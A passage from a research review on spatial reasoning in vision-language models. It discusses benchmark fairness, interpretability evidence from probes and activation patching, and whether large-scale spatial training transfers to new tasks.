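Experiments with tools support a similar conclusion. *World2Mind* (2026) gives models a toolkit that maps the scene and describes its layout independently of the viewer's position. The toolkit improved GPT-5.2's score on VSI-Bench by 7.3% and Claude Opus 4.6's by 17.7%, with Claude's largest gain, 30.6%, in route planning. In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026), models could use a tool that drew a solid object from any angle, but they still didn't solve rotation problems reliably. The mapping toolkit did much of the interpretation for the models, while the drawing tool gave them more pictures to interpret. A higher score with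 the mapping toolkit therefore shows that a model can use a map it is given, but doesn't show whether it can make one itself.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test has to make sure that neither people nor models fail for a reason unrelated to the skill being tested. It doesn't have to give them identical conditions, which is often impossible.

Time limits are the easiest test condition to overlook because, for a model, they are limits on output length. Cai and colleagues allowed models about 16,000 tokens per answer on a test of 1,180 spatial problems. Grok-4 reached that limit on more than 300 of them, so at least a quarter of its answers were incomplete. People took VSI-Bench without a time limit, so models should also have enough tokens to finish, and testers should report how often a model runs out.

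If a model may run code to rotate a set of coordinates, its score should be compared with that of people who have paper, a ruler and perhaps a computer. Alternatively, both the model and the people could work without tools. A score with tools is better evidence of what a system can do at work than of what the model can do by itself.

Practice is harder to equalise. A model may have trained on thousands of questions from the same template, while a volunteer sees the format for the first time but has decades of experience moving around real spaces. New games, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, reduce the model's advantage from practising the format. For everyday scenes, testers can give both sides the same few worked examples and report whether the model has had special training.

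Resolution matters because some models compress a picture heavily before the language model receives it, so a person looking at the original file sees more detail. Asking the model a simple question about the details the task depends on, such as what colour the small box is, is a better remedy than lowering the quality of the human's picture. If the model can't answer, its failure on the spatial question doesn't show that it reasons poorly about space. Ramakrishnan and colleagues ran a check of this kind and found that the models they tested could read the inputs but still failed the spatial tasks.

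The number of attempts can distort both model and human scores. A model that has an independent 40% chance of solving each problem on each try will solve 64% of them if it gets two tries. Having several people try each puzzle can inflate a human baseline in a similar way. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), people can solve 100% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the series, meaning that at least two of the two to ten people who tried each puzzle solved it. If eight people each had an independent 60% chance of solving each puzzle, about 99% of the puzzles would meet that standard, even though each person's expected score would be 60%. To compare a model with a typical person, testers need the average score of individuals on a first attempt.

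### Should a general intelligence cope with any format?

Someone might object that a model's sensitivity to format is itself evidence that it isn't generally intelligent. People answer spatial questions whether they are spoken, drawn or printed, and they don't need an engineer to adjust the settings first. A system that can add two grids in text but not in a picture would fail that standard.

Expecting a model to handle "any reasonable format" is fair for formats that people handle easily. The people in SPACE scored 98% at adding grids in either version, so GPT-4o's drop to 40.5% was a real weakness that would have hurt anyone relying on it to read a floor plan. But format affects people's scores too. They fell 23 points when Wasi and colleagues removed the answer options, and 16 points when overhead maps became grids of characters. If "any reasonable format" means any format in which people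 do well, the standard favors human eyes and habits, and one could build an equally one-sided standard around text that favors models.

The objection also gives a reason not to call a system generally intelligent, which is not the conclusion its proponents usually want. Failing in one format and succeeding in another shows that an ability is unreliable. The same pattern counts equally against saying that the ability is missing, since a system without it would fail in both formats. For the third premise, the most telling failures are those that persist under every reasonable change of conditions. Turned objects in the four-picture task are the best candidate so far, because Astra still missed most of them with advice, with tools and even with exact camera positions.

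## Whether models hold spatial information that they fail to use

GPT-6 Astra's answers can't show why it misses most of the turned objects in the four-picture task. Its image encoder may not record which way a chair is facing, or its language model may receive that information and not use it. Information that never reaches the language model would point to a missing ability, while information that arrives and goes unused would be a failure of performance. To tell these apart, researchers look at a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer on the way to an answer. (A layer is one of the processing steps stacked inside the model.)

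### Reading a property with a probe

The simplest tool is a linear probe. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations record if a cup is to the left or right of a plate. They show the model several hundred labelled pictures and save the activation $h$ from the same layer each time. They then fit a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p(\text{right}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

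is close to 1 when the cup is on the right and close to 0 when it is on the left. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Finally, they test the probe on new pictures.

In an invented example, each activation has only three numbers and the fitted values are $w = (0.1, 2, 0)$ and $b = -1$. For a picture with the activation $(0.2, 1.5, -0.4)$, the sum is 0.02 + 3 + 0 − 1 = 2.02, and $\sigma(2.02)$ is about 0.88, so the probe's output is "right". For $(0.3, -0.6, 0.8)$, the sum is −2.17 and $\sigma(-2.17)$ is about 0.10, so the output is "left". In this model, the middle number contains nearly all the information about position.

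Real activations are much longer (3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B), so a probe can easily find accidental patterns in its training pictures, which is why the test on new pictures matters. Many researchers also train a second probe on shuffled labels, to see how well a probe does when the labels have no real connection to the pictures.

### Probes that do better than the model

Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026), in *Sophon*, tested models on pictures of two overlaid sets of coloured points. The sets match except for one change of position, size or rotation. The pictures contain no furniture or streets, so a model can't rely on how such things are usually arranged. A typical question asks which way the red points should move to line up with the blue ones. Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 47% and 52%, close to chance. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "counterclockwise" to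 all 200 questions about rotation.

Gazak and colleagues found that probes could tell left from right 80% to 86% of the time at every depth they tried in the language models, including the last layer. The models also scored about 40 points higher when they received the positions as written coordinates. The researchers conclude that the fault lies in how information gets from the picture to the answer, not in the models' spatial ability.

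The evidence that models hold spatial information they fail to use is much better for shifts than for rotations. In the image encoders, probes identified the direction of a shift or a change in size 97% to 100% of the time, but the direction of a rotation only 57% to 78% of the time. In the language models, the probes tested only left and right. So Gazak and colleagues haven't shown that information about rotation, on which models do worst in many tests, reaches the language model intact.

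*CueClash* (2026) reports a similar gap for how objects are arranged in depth. In two open models, probes recovered objects' positions without compressing the scene's depth, but the models' own maps and answers were much less accurate.

In another experiment, which used a larger and more recent model, researchers showed people and models two opposite views of an object built from 10 to 15 coloured cubes and asked how many cubes there were of each colour. People got every count right 93.3% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B did so for only 3.0% of the objects, but a probe on the input to its language model recovered all the counts for 65.0% of them. The model therefore seems to lose the information after the picture reaches its language model.

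The comparison favours the probe, which had trained on 800 such objects while the model had no practice. Other probes, which used activations averaged over each picture and trained on far fewer objects, got at most 3.5% of the objects right. A probe may therefore fail because the information is missing or because the probe is too simple to find it.

### Why a successful probe doesn't show use

A probe finds anything in the activations that correlates with the right answer, whether or not the model uses it. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), which probes how a model judges hazards on building sites, makes this distinction and separately tests whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

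Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, show that an accurate probe can be misleading. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was in relation to another from the camera's point of view, then repeated every question with a plain grey image instead of the photograph. Chance accuracy is 50% throughout.

| Direction | Probe | Model with photograph | Model with grey image |
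|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9% | 82.4% | 49.4% |
| Above or below | 94.1% | 58.5% | 59.6% |
| In front or behind | 77.2% | 31.4% | 45.1% |

The model clearly used the photograph to tell left from right. The probe did best on above and below, yet the model answered those questions no better with the photograph than without it. When Liao and colleagues amplified the signal for above and below inside the model, its accuracy rose from 59% to 79%. The amplification seems to have mostly improved the model's guessing rather than recovered hidden knowledge, since accuracy rose almost as much with grey images (19 points) as with photographs (21 points).

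Liao and colleagues think the probe picked up the model's habit of answering "above", but a fixed habit can't explain 94% because it would be the same for every picture. The names of the objects are a more likely source, since lamps usually hang above tables. Even with grey images, the model averaged 70% when both answers counted equally, so it must be able to guess some answers from the wording. Training the probe on activations from grey images would show how much of the 94% came from the photographs.

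On questions about front and behind, the model did worse than chance with the photograph and close to chance without it, so it used the picture but got the direction backwards. Most of the 14 models in the study did the same. However, Qwen2.5-VL-7B could judge which of two objects was closer to the camera on a different test. Changing the wording to "closer" and "farther" on the original test didn't help, so either something about those photographs reverses the model's judgement or the test's answer key needs checking.

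### Swapping activations between two runs

Activation patching tests more directly whether a model uses what it holds. Researchers run the model on two inputs, $x$ and $x'$, and copy an activation from the second run into the first. If $f$ is the model and $h_\ell$ its activation at layer $\ell$, the patched answer is

$$\hat{y} = f(x;\ h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell(x'))$$

If the answer changes in the way the copied activation predicts, then the model uses what that activation carries.

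Cui and colleagues did this with pictures of three coloured squares in a row. In the original picture, the left square is red and the right square is blue. The question is about the left square, so the correct answer is "red". The other picture has different colours, and its question is about the right square, which is black. The researchers copied the activation of the last word of the question from the model's run on the other picture into its run on the original, one layer at a time.

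Copying the activation had no effect in the first 20 layers of Qwen2-VL-7B. In the next three, it changed the answer to "blue", the colour on the right of the original picture, so the activation must have carried a position but no colour. In the remaining layers, it changed the answer to "black", so by then the activation carried the colour. The model had worked out which square the question referred to and then looked up its colour, which is good evidence that its answer depends on a simple spatial record.

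Patching can mislead when researchers swap too much or too little. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) reports that restoring the image encoder's entire output recovered 98% to 100% of the original answer. That is nearly guaranteed, because the language model receives the picture only through this output. Restoring any single attention head in the encoder (a unit that moves information between tokens) had little effect, which suggests that many heads share the information. Similarly, Cui and colleagues found that swapping only the image tokens for two squares didn't reliably change the answer, but swapping the strips of background around them as well did.

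In Cui and colleagues' best-known result, amplification corrected up to 55% of Qwen2-VL-2B's wrong answers on everyday photographs, but this figure counts an answer as corrected if any strength worked for that question. Random directions corrected 13% in the same model. The gains persisted when the researchers chose the strength on separate questions, so most of the effect is probably real.

### Positions attached to words

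Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, looked for the place where position passes from the picture into the text. They put an object such as a dog in each cell of a four-by-four grid and asked whether there was a dog in the picture. Each time, they saved the activation of the word "dog", written here as $\phi_o(i,j)$ for object $o$ in cell $(i,j)$. Subtracting that word's average over all 16 cells, $\bar{\phi}_o$, removes most of what the activation holds about dogs and leaves what it holds about position. Averaging the remainder over $N$ different objects gives

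$$\Delta(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\left(\phi_o(i,j) - \bar{\phi}_o\right)$$

which Kang and colleagues call a spatial ID. It works like a label meaning "top left" or "bottom right" that the model can attach to any object.

They then changed these labels while models answered questions about real photographs. In the median of 11 open models, swapping in the opposite label reversed about 64% of answers, compared with about 30% for random changes of the same size. Patching between photographs and their mirror images showed which layers were sensitive to each part of the input. Changing the image tokens affected the answer in early layers, changing the words for the objects affected it only in a narrow band of middle layers, and changing the text as a whole had a growing effect towards the final layers.

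Kang and colleagues also used the labels to locate mistakes, by comparing the positions attached to words with the true positions. When LLaVA 1.5 and Llama 3.2 answered wrongly, the labels tended to be wrong too. The later layers were reasoning correctly from a false position, so the error arose earlier. LLaVA's wrong answers were more sensitive to blurring other parts of the photograph than to blurring the object itself, which suggests that it had located the object badly. Llama's wrong answers didn't show this pattern, so Kang and colleagues suspect that its errors arise in the step that attaches positions to words. They call both diagnoses preliminary.

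In LLaVA 1.5, moving a label up or down also changed answers about whether an object was in front of or behind another. The model apparently doesn't separate height from depth. Objects farther away on a floor usually appear higher in a photograph, so confusing the two would often still lead to correct answers, but not for a lamp hanging close to the camera.

### When a position reaches the answer

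Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, asked when such a label starts to influence the answer. They tested ten open models on questions about which quarter of a photograph an object was in. For each quarter they calculated the average activation of the object's name, $C$, and then pushed the activation from one quarter towards another:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\left(C_{\text{target}} - C_{\text{source}}\right)$$

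with $\alpha = 5$. They measured how much more often this changed the answer to the target quarter than a random push of the same size did.

The push had almost no effect in the first eight or so layers of any model. It worked best in the middle layers, where it changed an extra 16% of answers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 33% in Janus-Pro-7B. Because the push was five times the natural difference between two quarters, this result shows that the answer *can* depend on this information, but not how much it normally does.

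The effect also depended on the instructions. It fell to nearly zero in eight of the ten models when Wang and Xu added "Let's think step by step", but was positive in all ten when they asked for a description of where the object appeared. This might help explain why written reasoning lowered spatial accuracy in Kancheti and colleagues' experiment.

But Wang and Xu took their main measurement immediately after the prompt, by checking which answer letter the model favoured. At that point, a model told to think step by step is about to start a sentence, not choose a letter. When they measured three models again just before the letter each one gave, the push did shift them towards the target. It also lowered the accuracy of complete, reasoned answers by 13 to 16 points in the models that could still do the task under that prompt. Step-by-step reasoning therefore delays or weakens the influence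 of position but doesn't remove it. Janus-Pro was an exception, since the push strongly changed its preferred letter but not the accuracy of its full answers.

### Whether the findings conflict

Garg and Shani (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*. They find that models represent spatial relations less faithfully than a simple count of the words in a caption does. They change one word in a caption, such as "on" to "beneath", and test whether a probe trained on unedited captions identifies the new relation. Their score is the probe's accuracy minus chance.

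CLIP summarises a whole caption in a single vector, and its score for spatial relations was only 0.07, compared with 0.37 for a probe given only word counts. For colours, the two scores were close, at 0.31 and 0.33. A probe on the spatial word's own activation scored 0.93, nearly the maximum, so CLIP had encoded the word but lost it in the summary vector. Part of the loss comes from fitting about five sentences into one vector, since the spatial score rose to 0.49 when the caption contained only the edited sentence.

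Garg and Shani never changed the picture or probed an image encoder. The other researchers followed spatial information from pictures.

| Study | Models | Activations examined | What happened to the spatial information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gazak and colleagues | Four open models, 7–8 billion parameters | Image encoders and language models | Left and right stayed readable, but answers were near chance |
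| Kang and colleagues | 11 open models, up to 14 billion | Words that name objects | Position affected answers, but was often wrong when two of the models failed |
| Wang and Xu | Ten open models, 4–32 billion | Words that name objects, and the end of the prompt | Position affected answers from the middle layers on |
| Garg and Shani | CLIP, SigLIP and LLaVA 1.5 | Text only | The spatial word was readable in place, but mostly lost in the summary |

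The results are compatible. A caption summary loses relations, but the language model in a vision-language model doesn't depend on one, because it can attend to every earlier word and image token. In LLaVA 1.5, the only such model that Garg and Shani tested, the score was 0.12 at the last token of the prompt, which they treat as the summary, but at least 0.86 at the spatial word itself. The last token is used to predict what comes next, which doesn't require storing every relation in the caption.

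*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* reports that in two text-only language models, information about positions was clearest in the middle layers and faded towards the end. The paper treats this as a weakness, but the models may simply have no longer needed the information. In the experiment with coloured squares, information about colour also replaced information about position in the last layers, once the model had used the position to find the answer.

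### Position, orientation and shape

All these experiments mainly concern position, which is seldom the hardest part of a spatial test. In *SpatialProbe*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared position with orientation and shape in 18 open models, using simulated objects on a table. They checked whether a probe could read each property from the activations, whether the activations changed correctly when the model had to imagine a movement, and whether editing the activations changed the answer.

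To test an imagined rotation, they showed the model a mug and told it in words that the mug turned by 90 degrees. The model never saw the turned mug. If $E(x)$ is the activation for the original picture, $g$ the rotation, $x_g$ the picture after it, and $T$ whatever the model does with the description, then a model that imagines the rotation correctly should satisfy

$$T(E(x), g) \approx E(x_g)$$

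This resembles the condition that Lyu and colleagues set for image encoders, but it doesn't restrict how the model carries out the rotation. Yang and colleagues counted only scenes where a probe could read the handle's direction from both the original picture and the picture after the turn, so any failure had to come from the imagined rotation. They also subtracted the success rate for descriptions in which a different object turned, because the word "rotate" alone might affect the probe.

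The models recorded objects' positions, updated them when they read about a movement, and used them in their answers. They also recorded which way objects faced, but didn't reliably update this after an imagined rotation. The researchers tested shape by asking whether two block figures would fit together, and found that it was already hard to read from the original picture.

The finding about orientation is more convincing than the one about shape, because the probes had already decoded orientation successfully. It also agrees with the results from text-only models, where probes for orientation did no better than predicting the average and Qwen2.5-7B's answers were near chance. The finding about shape could result from the probing method. Yang and colleagues averaged activations over an object's tokens, as in the experiment that nearly missed the coloured cubes. Whether two figures fit together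 also depends on how their shapes combine, and a linear probe can miss this even if the activations encode both shapes exactly.

This pattern resembles Astra's results on the four-picture task, where it finds most swapped objects but few turned ones. But Astra sees the turned chair and has to compare it across camera positions, while the models in *SpatialProbe* have to imagine the turn.

### Unused information and missing abilities

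Finding spatial information in a model with a probe doesn't show that the model could use it if given the right prompt. An image file contains everything a viewer needs to tell whether a chair has turned, but the file has no spatial ability. A model's activations are evidence of ability only to the extent that the model can use them. If a model answers correctly after a change of wording, it could already do the task. If it succeeds only after researchers retrain some of its layers or edit its activations, it has the necessary information but can't yet use it to do the task.

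The argument's third premise is often wrong about how small open models handle position. They frequently hold the information and sometimes use it, so a low score can be a failure of performance. When LLaVA 1.5 attaches the wrong position to a word, the information it needs is missing by that stage, but the fault may lie in one component, such as the image encoder, which developers can retrain or replace. The best support for the premise comes from imagined rotation. The models have the starting orientation and the description of the turn but don't work out the result, so a better prompt would help only if it got them to do the rotation in some other way.

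These findings may not hold for the strongest models. The experiments require access to activations, so researchers use open models, the largest of which here has 32 billion parameters. On the test with coloured points, where the smaller models were near chance, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 77% and 83%, close to the human range of 84% to 94%. Whatever kept the small models from using left and right has mostly gone in these larger ones. But accuracy doesn't always rise with size. In the InternVL3 family, accuracy on front and behind fell from 38% to 28% as the models grew.

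To find out why Astra misses turned objects, researchers would have to train a probe on its activations to detect whether a chair has turned between two pictures. If the probe found turns that Astra missed, they could use patching to see where the information stops affecting the answer. Only OpenAI, or someone it gave access to, could run that experiment.

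## Whether training closes the gap and carries over to new tasks

Developers can train a model on spatial questions without knowing where it loses spatial information. The results of this training test the argument's fourth premise, that further training of the same kind won't supply the missing ability.

If the models' design limits their spatial reasoning, training on more spatial examples should bring small gains, or gains confined to the kind of question in the examples. Large gains that carry over to quite different tests would count heavily against such a limit, and are what we would expect if the models had only lacked experience. Small gains would be weaker evidence, since the examples themselves could be inadequate. Mallahnezhad, Jafaripour and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Data-Centric Understanding of Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* that improvement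 after adding data doesn't settle the matter either, because the design and the training objective may still contribute to the weakness.

### Eight million spatial questions

The largest experiment here is SenseNova-SI, which the Chinese company SenseTime first released in November 2025. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* describes its 8.5 million training questions. About 0.6 million are general questions about pictures, and 3.3 million come from public spatial datasets. The developers made the other 4.5 million after noticing that the public datasets contained mostly questions about sizes, distances and simple relations, and few about changes of viewpoint.

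Most of the new questions come from places that other researchers scanned in 3D. For some of these scans, a program projects the scanned points onto each photograph to find which objects are visible. It then picks sets of photographs that overlap enough to be connected, but not so much that matching them is trivial. In a video, for instance, it adds a frame if 3% to 20% of the points in it have already appeared in the chosen frames. The program drops questions that could refer to either of two objects of the same kind, or whose answer falls on the border between two directions.

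The developers trained four open models on these questions without changing their architecture. The table shows how one of them, InternVL3-8B, improved.

| Training examples | VSI-Bench | MMSI-Bench | MindCube |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 28.0 | 41.5 |
| 1 million | 56.3 | 36.0 | 58.8 |
| 3 million | 64.4 | 41.9 | 81.1 |
| 5 million | 65.9 | 40.8 | 81.7 |
| 8 million | 68.7 | 43.3 | 85.6 |
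| People | 79.2 | 97.2 | 94.5 |

The model improved most on MindCube, a set of questions about scenes seen from a few viewpoints. But this gain is the weakest evidence of transfer, because the training data included MindCube's own training questions. MMSI-Bench is a better test of transfer because experts wrote its questions by hand, so the model can't have practised on the same templates. Corrected for guessing, the model's score on MMSI-Bench rose from 4% to 24%.

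The curves flatten after about three million examples, by which point the model had made 84% to 91% of its eventual gains on these three tests. On MMSI-Bench, its error rate fell from 64.0% at one million examples to 56.7% at eight million, so each of the three doublings of the data removed about 4% of the remaining errors on average. At that pace, matching the human error rate of 2.8% would take about 75 more doublings. The curve can't show whether errors are approaching a floor or would keep falling very slowly, but in either case more questions of this kind are not a practical way to reach human accuracy. The developers also think data alone is unlikely to be enough.

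On VSI-Bench, the final model scores 17 points higher than people on the three measurement tasks and 27 points lower on the other five. The ten-point gap in the overall score therefore understates how far the model is behind people on those five tasks.

### How much of the gain came from the pictures

Many spatial questions can be answered from their wording alone, so the developers trained one copy of InternVL3-8B on 800,000 of the examples and a control copy on the same examples without the images.

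| Test | Before training | Trained with images | Trained on text only | Share of the gain that text alone produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 42.1 | 60.9 | 50.2 | 43% |
| ViewSpatial | 38.6 | 52.5 | 44.1 | 40% |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | 38.5 | 53.8 | 42.4 | 25% |
| SITE | 41.1 | 47.7 | 42.5 | 21% |
| MindCube | 41.5 | 56.9 | 44.2 | 18% |
| MMSI-Bench | 28.0 | 36.4 | 28.2 | 2% |

On the debiased version of VSI-Bench, the examples raised the score by 15.3 points with images and by 3.9 without them. About three quarters of the larger gain therefore depended on training with images, as did nearly all of the gain on MMSI-Bench. This is much stronger evidence of learning to use images than Brown and colleagues found in LLaVA-Video, whose score rose almost as much without the video as with it.

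The control also shows that gains can stop early. On SITE, the broadest of these tests because it draws on more than thirty datasets, the model scored 47.7 with 800,000 training examples and the same with the full set of eight million.

### Which skills improved

Progress on MMSI-Bench varied much more by question type than the average suggests. After training, InternVL3-8B's score rose from 33.7% to 69.9% on questions about where a region of the scene lies in relation to the camera. Its score fell from 34.2% to 32.9% on questions about how an object had moved, and rose only from 24.8% to 27.8% on those that need several steps of reasoning. People score at least 96% on all three types. The uneven gains may reflect a shortage of suitable examples, since the training data contained many questions about viewpoint but few that combined several skills. They could also reflect a model design that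 can learn viewpoints but struggles with longer chains of reasoning.

Training on one spatial skill sometimes improved others. Training on more than a million perspective-taking examples raised scores by 84% of their starting value on perspective taking and by 46% on mental reconstruction. But training on spatial relations alone lowered scores by 62% on mental reconstruction and by 19% on perspective taking. If these skills share an underlying spatial ability, only some kinds of training seem to improve it.

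Training on a single dataset can do more harm than good. Only four of ten versions of InternVL3-8B, each trained on a different dataset, improved on average across five benchmarks. The version trained on VSI-590K, the dataset behind Cambrian-S, rose from 42.1 to 64.0 on VSI-Bench but fell from 41.5 to 26.7 on MindCube, where guessing would score 33. Some of these losses may have occurred because the models learned one style of answer and used it everywhere, rather than because their spatial reasoning got worse.

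The benefit also depended on the starting model. Across eight benchmarks, the full training set added an average of 15.8 points to InternVL3-8B and 7.5 to the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. Without MindCube, the average gains fall to 11.7 and 2.3. Qwen3-VL-8B started with higher scores and may already have learned much of what such examples teach. If so, training on them can bring a weaker model up to the level of a stronger one without improving the stronger one much.

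### Gains on tests in other formats

*Ouroboros-Spatial* used far fewer examples and tried to choose them well. A model looks at a scanned room and writes spatial questions, together with short programs that compute the answers from the scan. A second copy trains on the questions. Its confidence in the correct answer then shows which questions were useful. For an answer $a$ made of $L$ tokens,

$$p = \exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\log P(a^{\ell})\right)$$

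where $P(a^{\ell})$ is the probability the model gave to each correct token, given the pictures, the question and the tokens before it. If the answer is "140" and the model gives its three digits probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, then $p$ is about 0.65. A question above 0.9 counts as too easy and one below 0.1 as too hard, and in the next round the first copy writes fewer questions like either.

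Four rounds produced 25,600 examples. Training on them raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score on VSI-Bench by 9.9 points and Qwen3-VL-8B's by 6.8, but a fifth round added almost nothing to the larger model's score. On five other spatial benchmarks, the average gains were 1.5 and 1.3 points, less than a fifth as large. The training rooms came from the same three collections as the VSI-Bench rooms, although no room appeared in both. Over a third of the smaller model's gain on VSI-Bench came from estimating floor area, a task on which it already matched people before training. It got slightly worse at route planning, which the training questions did not cover.

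Other studies report better transfer. Wasi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on their own benchmark, and it gained 5.2 to 11.7 points on three outside tests. *MultihopSpatial* (2026) reports that training on questions with several spatial conditions improved Qwen3-VL-4B on all five outside tests and made it a better starting point for controlling robots. Both models are small and had a lot of room to improve.

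*Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (2026) trained a larger one, Qwen3.6-35B, on up to 50,000 examples. Most of the gains on outside tests had appeared by 10,000. The model's success rate at navigation rose only from 8.1% to at most 11.8%, and more data didn't reliably help. SenseNova-SI's success rate with a simulated robot arm rose more, from 10.4% to 16.6% on instructions with spatial words. But those percentages are what 5 and 8 successes in 48 attempts would give, so the difference could easily be luck.

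### Rotation, projection and completion

Tests with abstract shapes can show more clearly what carries over from training, because knowledge about rooms doesn't help solve them. In *PURESPACE*, Li, Zhang and colleagues generated blocks shaped like irregular staircases and asked three kinds of question. Depending on the question, the solver picks the option that shows the block turned (rotation), shows it from above (projection), or would fit onto it to make a cube (completion). The wrong options come from other blocks in the easy version and from the same block with one corner moved in the hard version.

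People scored 97% on the easy questions and 94% on the hard ones. The best general models were GPT-5 on the easy questions, at 39%, and GPT-4o on the hard ones, at 45%. Random guessing would score 25%. Both models' scores are now out of date. GPT-4o did better on the hard questions than on the easy ones, and it may have done so by choosing the option most like the rest. This works well on hard questions because each wrong option differs from the right one by a single corner, while two wrong options usually differ from each other by two. GPT-4o did better on the hard questions only in projection and completion, where all the options show their shapes from the same angle.

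The researchers also trained a small image network on each task separately. The table gives its accuracy on easy and then hard questions.

| Trained on | Tested on rotation | Tested on projection | Tested on completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 97% / 85% | 34% / 21% | 23% / 27% |
| Projection | 24% / 23% | 100% / 100% | 70% / 67% |
| Completion | 26% / 26% | 26% / 18% | 100% / 99% |

Each network mastered its own task, but only the one trained on projection did much better than chance on another task. Li and colleagues conclude that such training teaches task-specific patterns instead of spatial representations that transfer. That may be true of these networks, but the result is weak evidence about vision-language models, because the networks receive only the pictures and not the question. A network trained on rotation therefore gets no instruction to look for the missing part of a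 cube instead.

A different system handled all three tasks. Its trained component describes a block's shape as a list of heights and corner positions, a graphics program draws the block from the required angle, and a vision-language model compares the drawing with the options. With GPT-4o making the comparison, accuracy was 97% on easy questions and 88% on hard ones. The same learned description of shape worked for all three tasks, which supports the idea that structured representations help with transfer. The researchers conclude that the models' errors come from perception rather than reasoning, but the graphics program also did the rotation, so the experiment can't show which of the two was the problem.

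Vision-language models can learn narrowly too. Using overlaid sets of coloured points, Gazak and colleagues found that training on about 1,000 examples raised models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to the overall accuracy of leading ones. Training only the early and middle layers of the language model produced nearly all of the gain, while training only the last layers produced at most 17% of it. Without such training, moving from 7 to 32 billion parameters added only 3.6 points. But training on a rectangular grid brought no improvement on a circular one, and models trained only on rotation still performed at chance on it. The models learned to answer particular questions but apparently did not learn a general method for comparing two arrangements.

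### The case that the design is at fault

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision*, argue that no amount of reasoning or scale will fix these failures while models encode a picture once and then reason about it in a space built for text. Let $z^*$ be an ideal record of the picture for the task, $f(x)$ what the encoder produces, and $\tilde{z}$ what anyone could recover after the conversion to text-like tokens. Then

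$$\|z^* - \tilde{z}\| \le \|z^* - f(x)\| + \|f(x) - \tilde{z}\|$$

so the total loss is at most what the encoder loses plus what the conversion loses. The inequality is correct, but it gives only an upper limit and would hold even if both losses were zero. To show that the conversion must lose something, they assume that it brings pictures with the same content but different geometry much closer together. That isn't enough. Shrinking a map brings all its towns closer together, but no two of them merge.

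In the Turing Eye Test, models try to read words hidden in scenes, distorted letters, characters in colour-blindness plates and fused Chinese characters. None of 15 models averaged more than 0.2% correct on a first attempt. Showing three models a few worked examples hardly helped.

Training only the image encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised the model's scores on the first three tasks from zero to 87%, 94% and 87%. Training only the language model or only the connecting layer left every score below 2%. This shows that the encoder was the source of the failure, but it also undercuts the argument about conversion, because the unchanged connecting layer and language model passed the information on once the encoder supplied it.

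Gao and colleagues reply that the gains didn't carry over to pictures in new styles, so the encoder may have memorised patterns, which is a fair objection to calling the problem solved. But models read the hidden words more easily when the researchers shrank the pictures, so part of the failure was in performance rather than ability. Reading disguised characters is also fairly different from spatial reasoning. In Gazak and colleagues' experiment, which asked about positions, training parts of the language model was enough.

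The 15 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and we don't know whether the newest ones would still score near zero. The closest later evidence is *Perceptual Gaps* (2026), which asked models to read letters drawn with keyboard characters. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini 3 models got essentially no answers completely right, although Gemini 3 Flash's answers to the image version were 55% similar to the correct ones. This test differs from the one the 15 models took, and GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 have come out since. Scores on floor plans and furniture rose quickly in 2026, so near-zero scores from 2025 are poor evidence of a permanent limit.

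If the design were the main problem, changing it should help. Alam and colleagues replaced the image encoder in LLaVA 1.5 with three others and kept the same training data. With AIMv2, an encoder that learns by predicting patches of the image as well as words, accuracy on a counting test rose from 46.8% to 73.9%. But on three of the seven spatial tests, including one that uses maps seen from above, the original model beat every modified version, including those with the new position codes. Qwen2.5-VL, which has the same basic design, beat all the variants on every test. It has a different encoder and far more training, so the comparison can't show which mattered.

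*SpatialBoost* (2026) trained image encoders through a language model, using written descriptions of spatial relations, and this worked better than training them on pixel-level targets. The result counts against the idea that linking pictures to text necessarily destroys spatial detail. What the text describes may matter more than the use of text itself, since ordinary captions rarely mention where anything is.

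### How strong a limit the results support

These experiments don't support the strongest claim, that the architecture can't represent what spatial tasks require. InternVL3-8B more than doubled its score on some viewpoint questions with its architecture unchanged, and most of its gain on the debiased test depended on the pictures. The results from the small model that Cao and colleagues trained on the four-picture task don't support the claim either.

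There is some evidence that the weakness persists despite training, but only for the kinds of training researchers have tried. Gains level off early, shrink outside the training format, and barely extend to object motion, multi-step problems or navigation. It is less clear whether the models' design or their training examples cause this. Nearly all the examples are questions about recorded scenes, and a model trained only on such questions gets no data on what happens when it moves something. Supporters of world models would expect training on the results of actions to improve spatial reasoning more.

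To separate these explanations, researchers could train two models that differ in one respect. One would encode each picture once, as now, and the other could return to the picture while reasoning, as Gao and colleagues propose. Both would train on the same examples, with one skill left out entirely, such as judging whether an object has turned. The researchers would then repeat the training with ten, a hundred and a thousand times as much data and fit each model's error rate to

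$$E(N) = E_\infty + aN^{-b}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $a$ and $b$ describe how quickly errors fall, and $E_\infty$ is the error that would remain however many examples the model saw. SenseNova-SI's curve covers only an eightfold increase, which is too little to estimate that floor. A network trained only on the left-out skill would have to confirm that pictures of this kind contain enough information to learn it.

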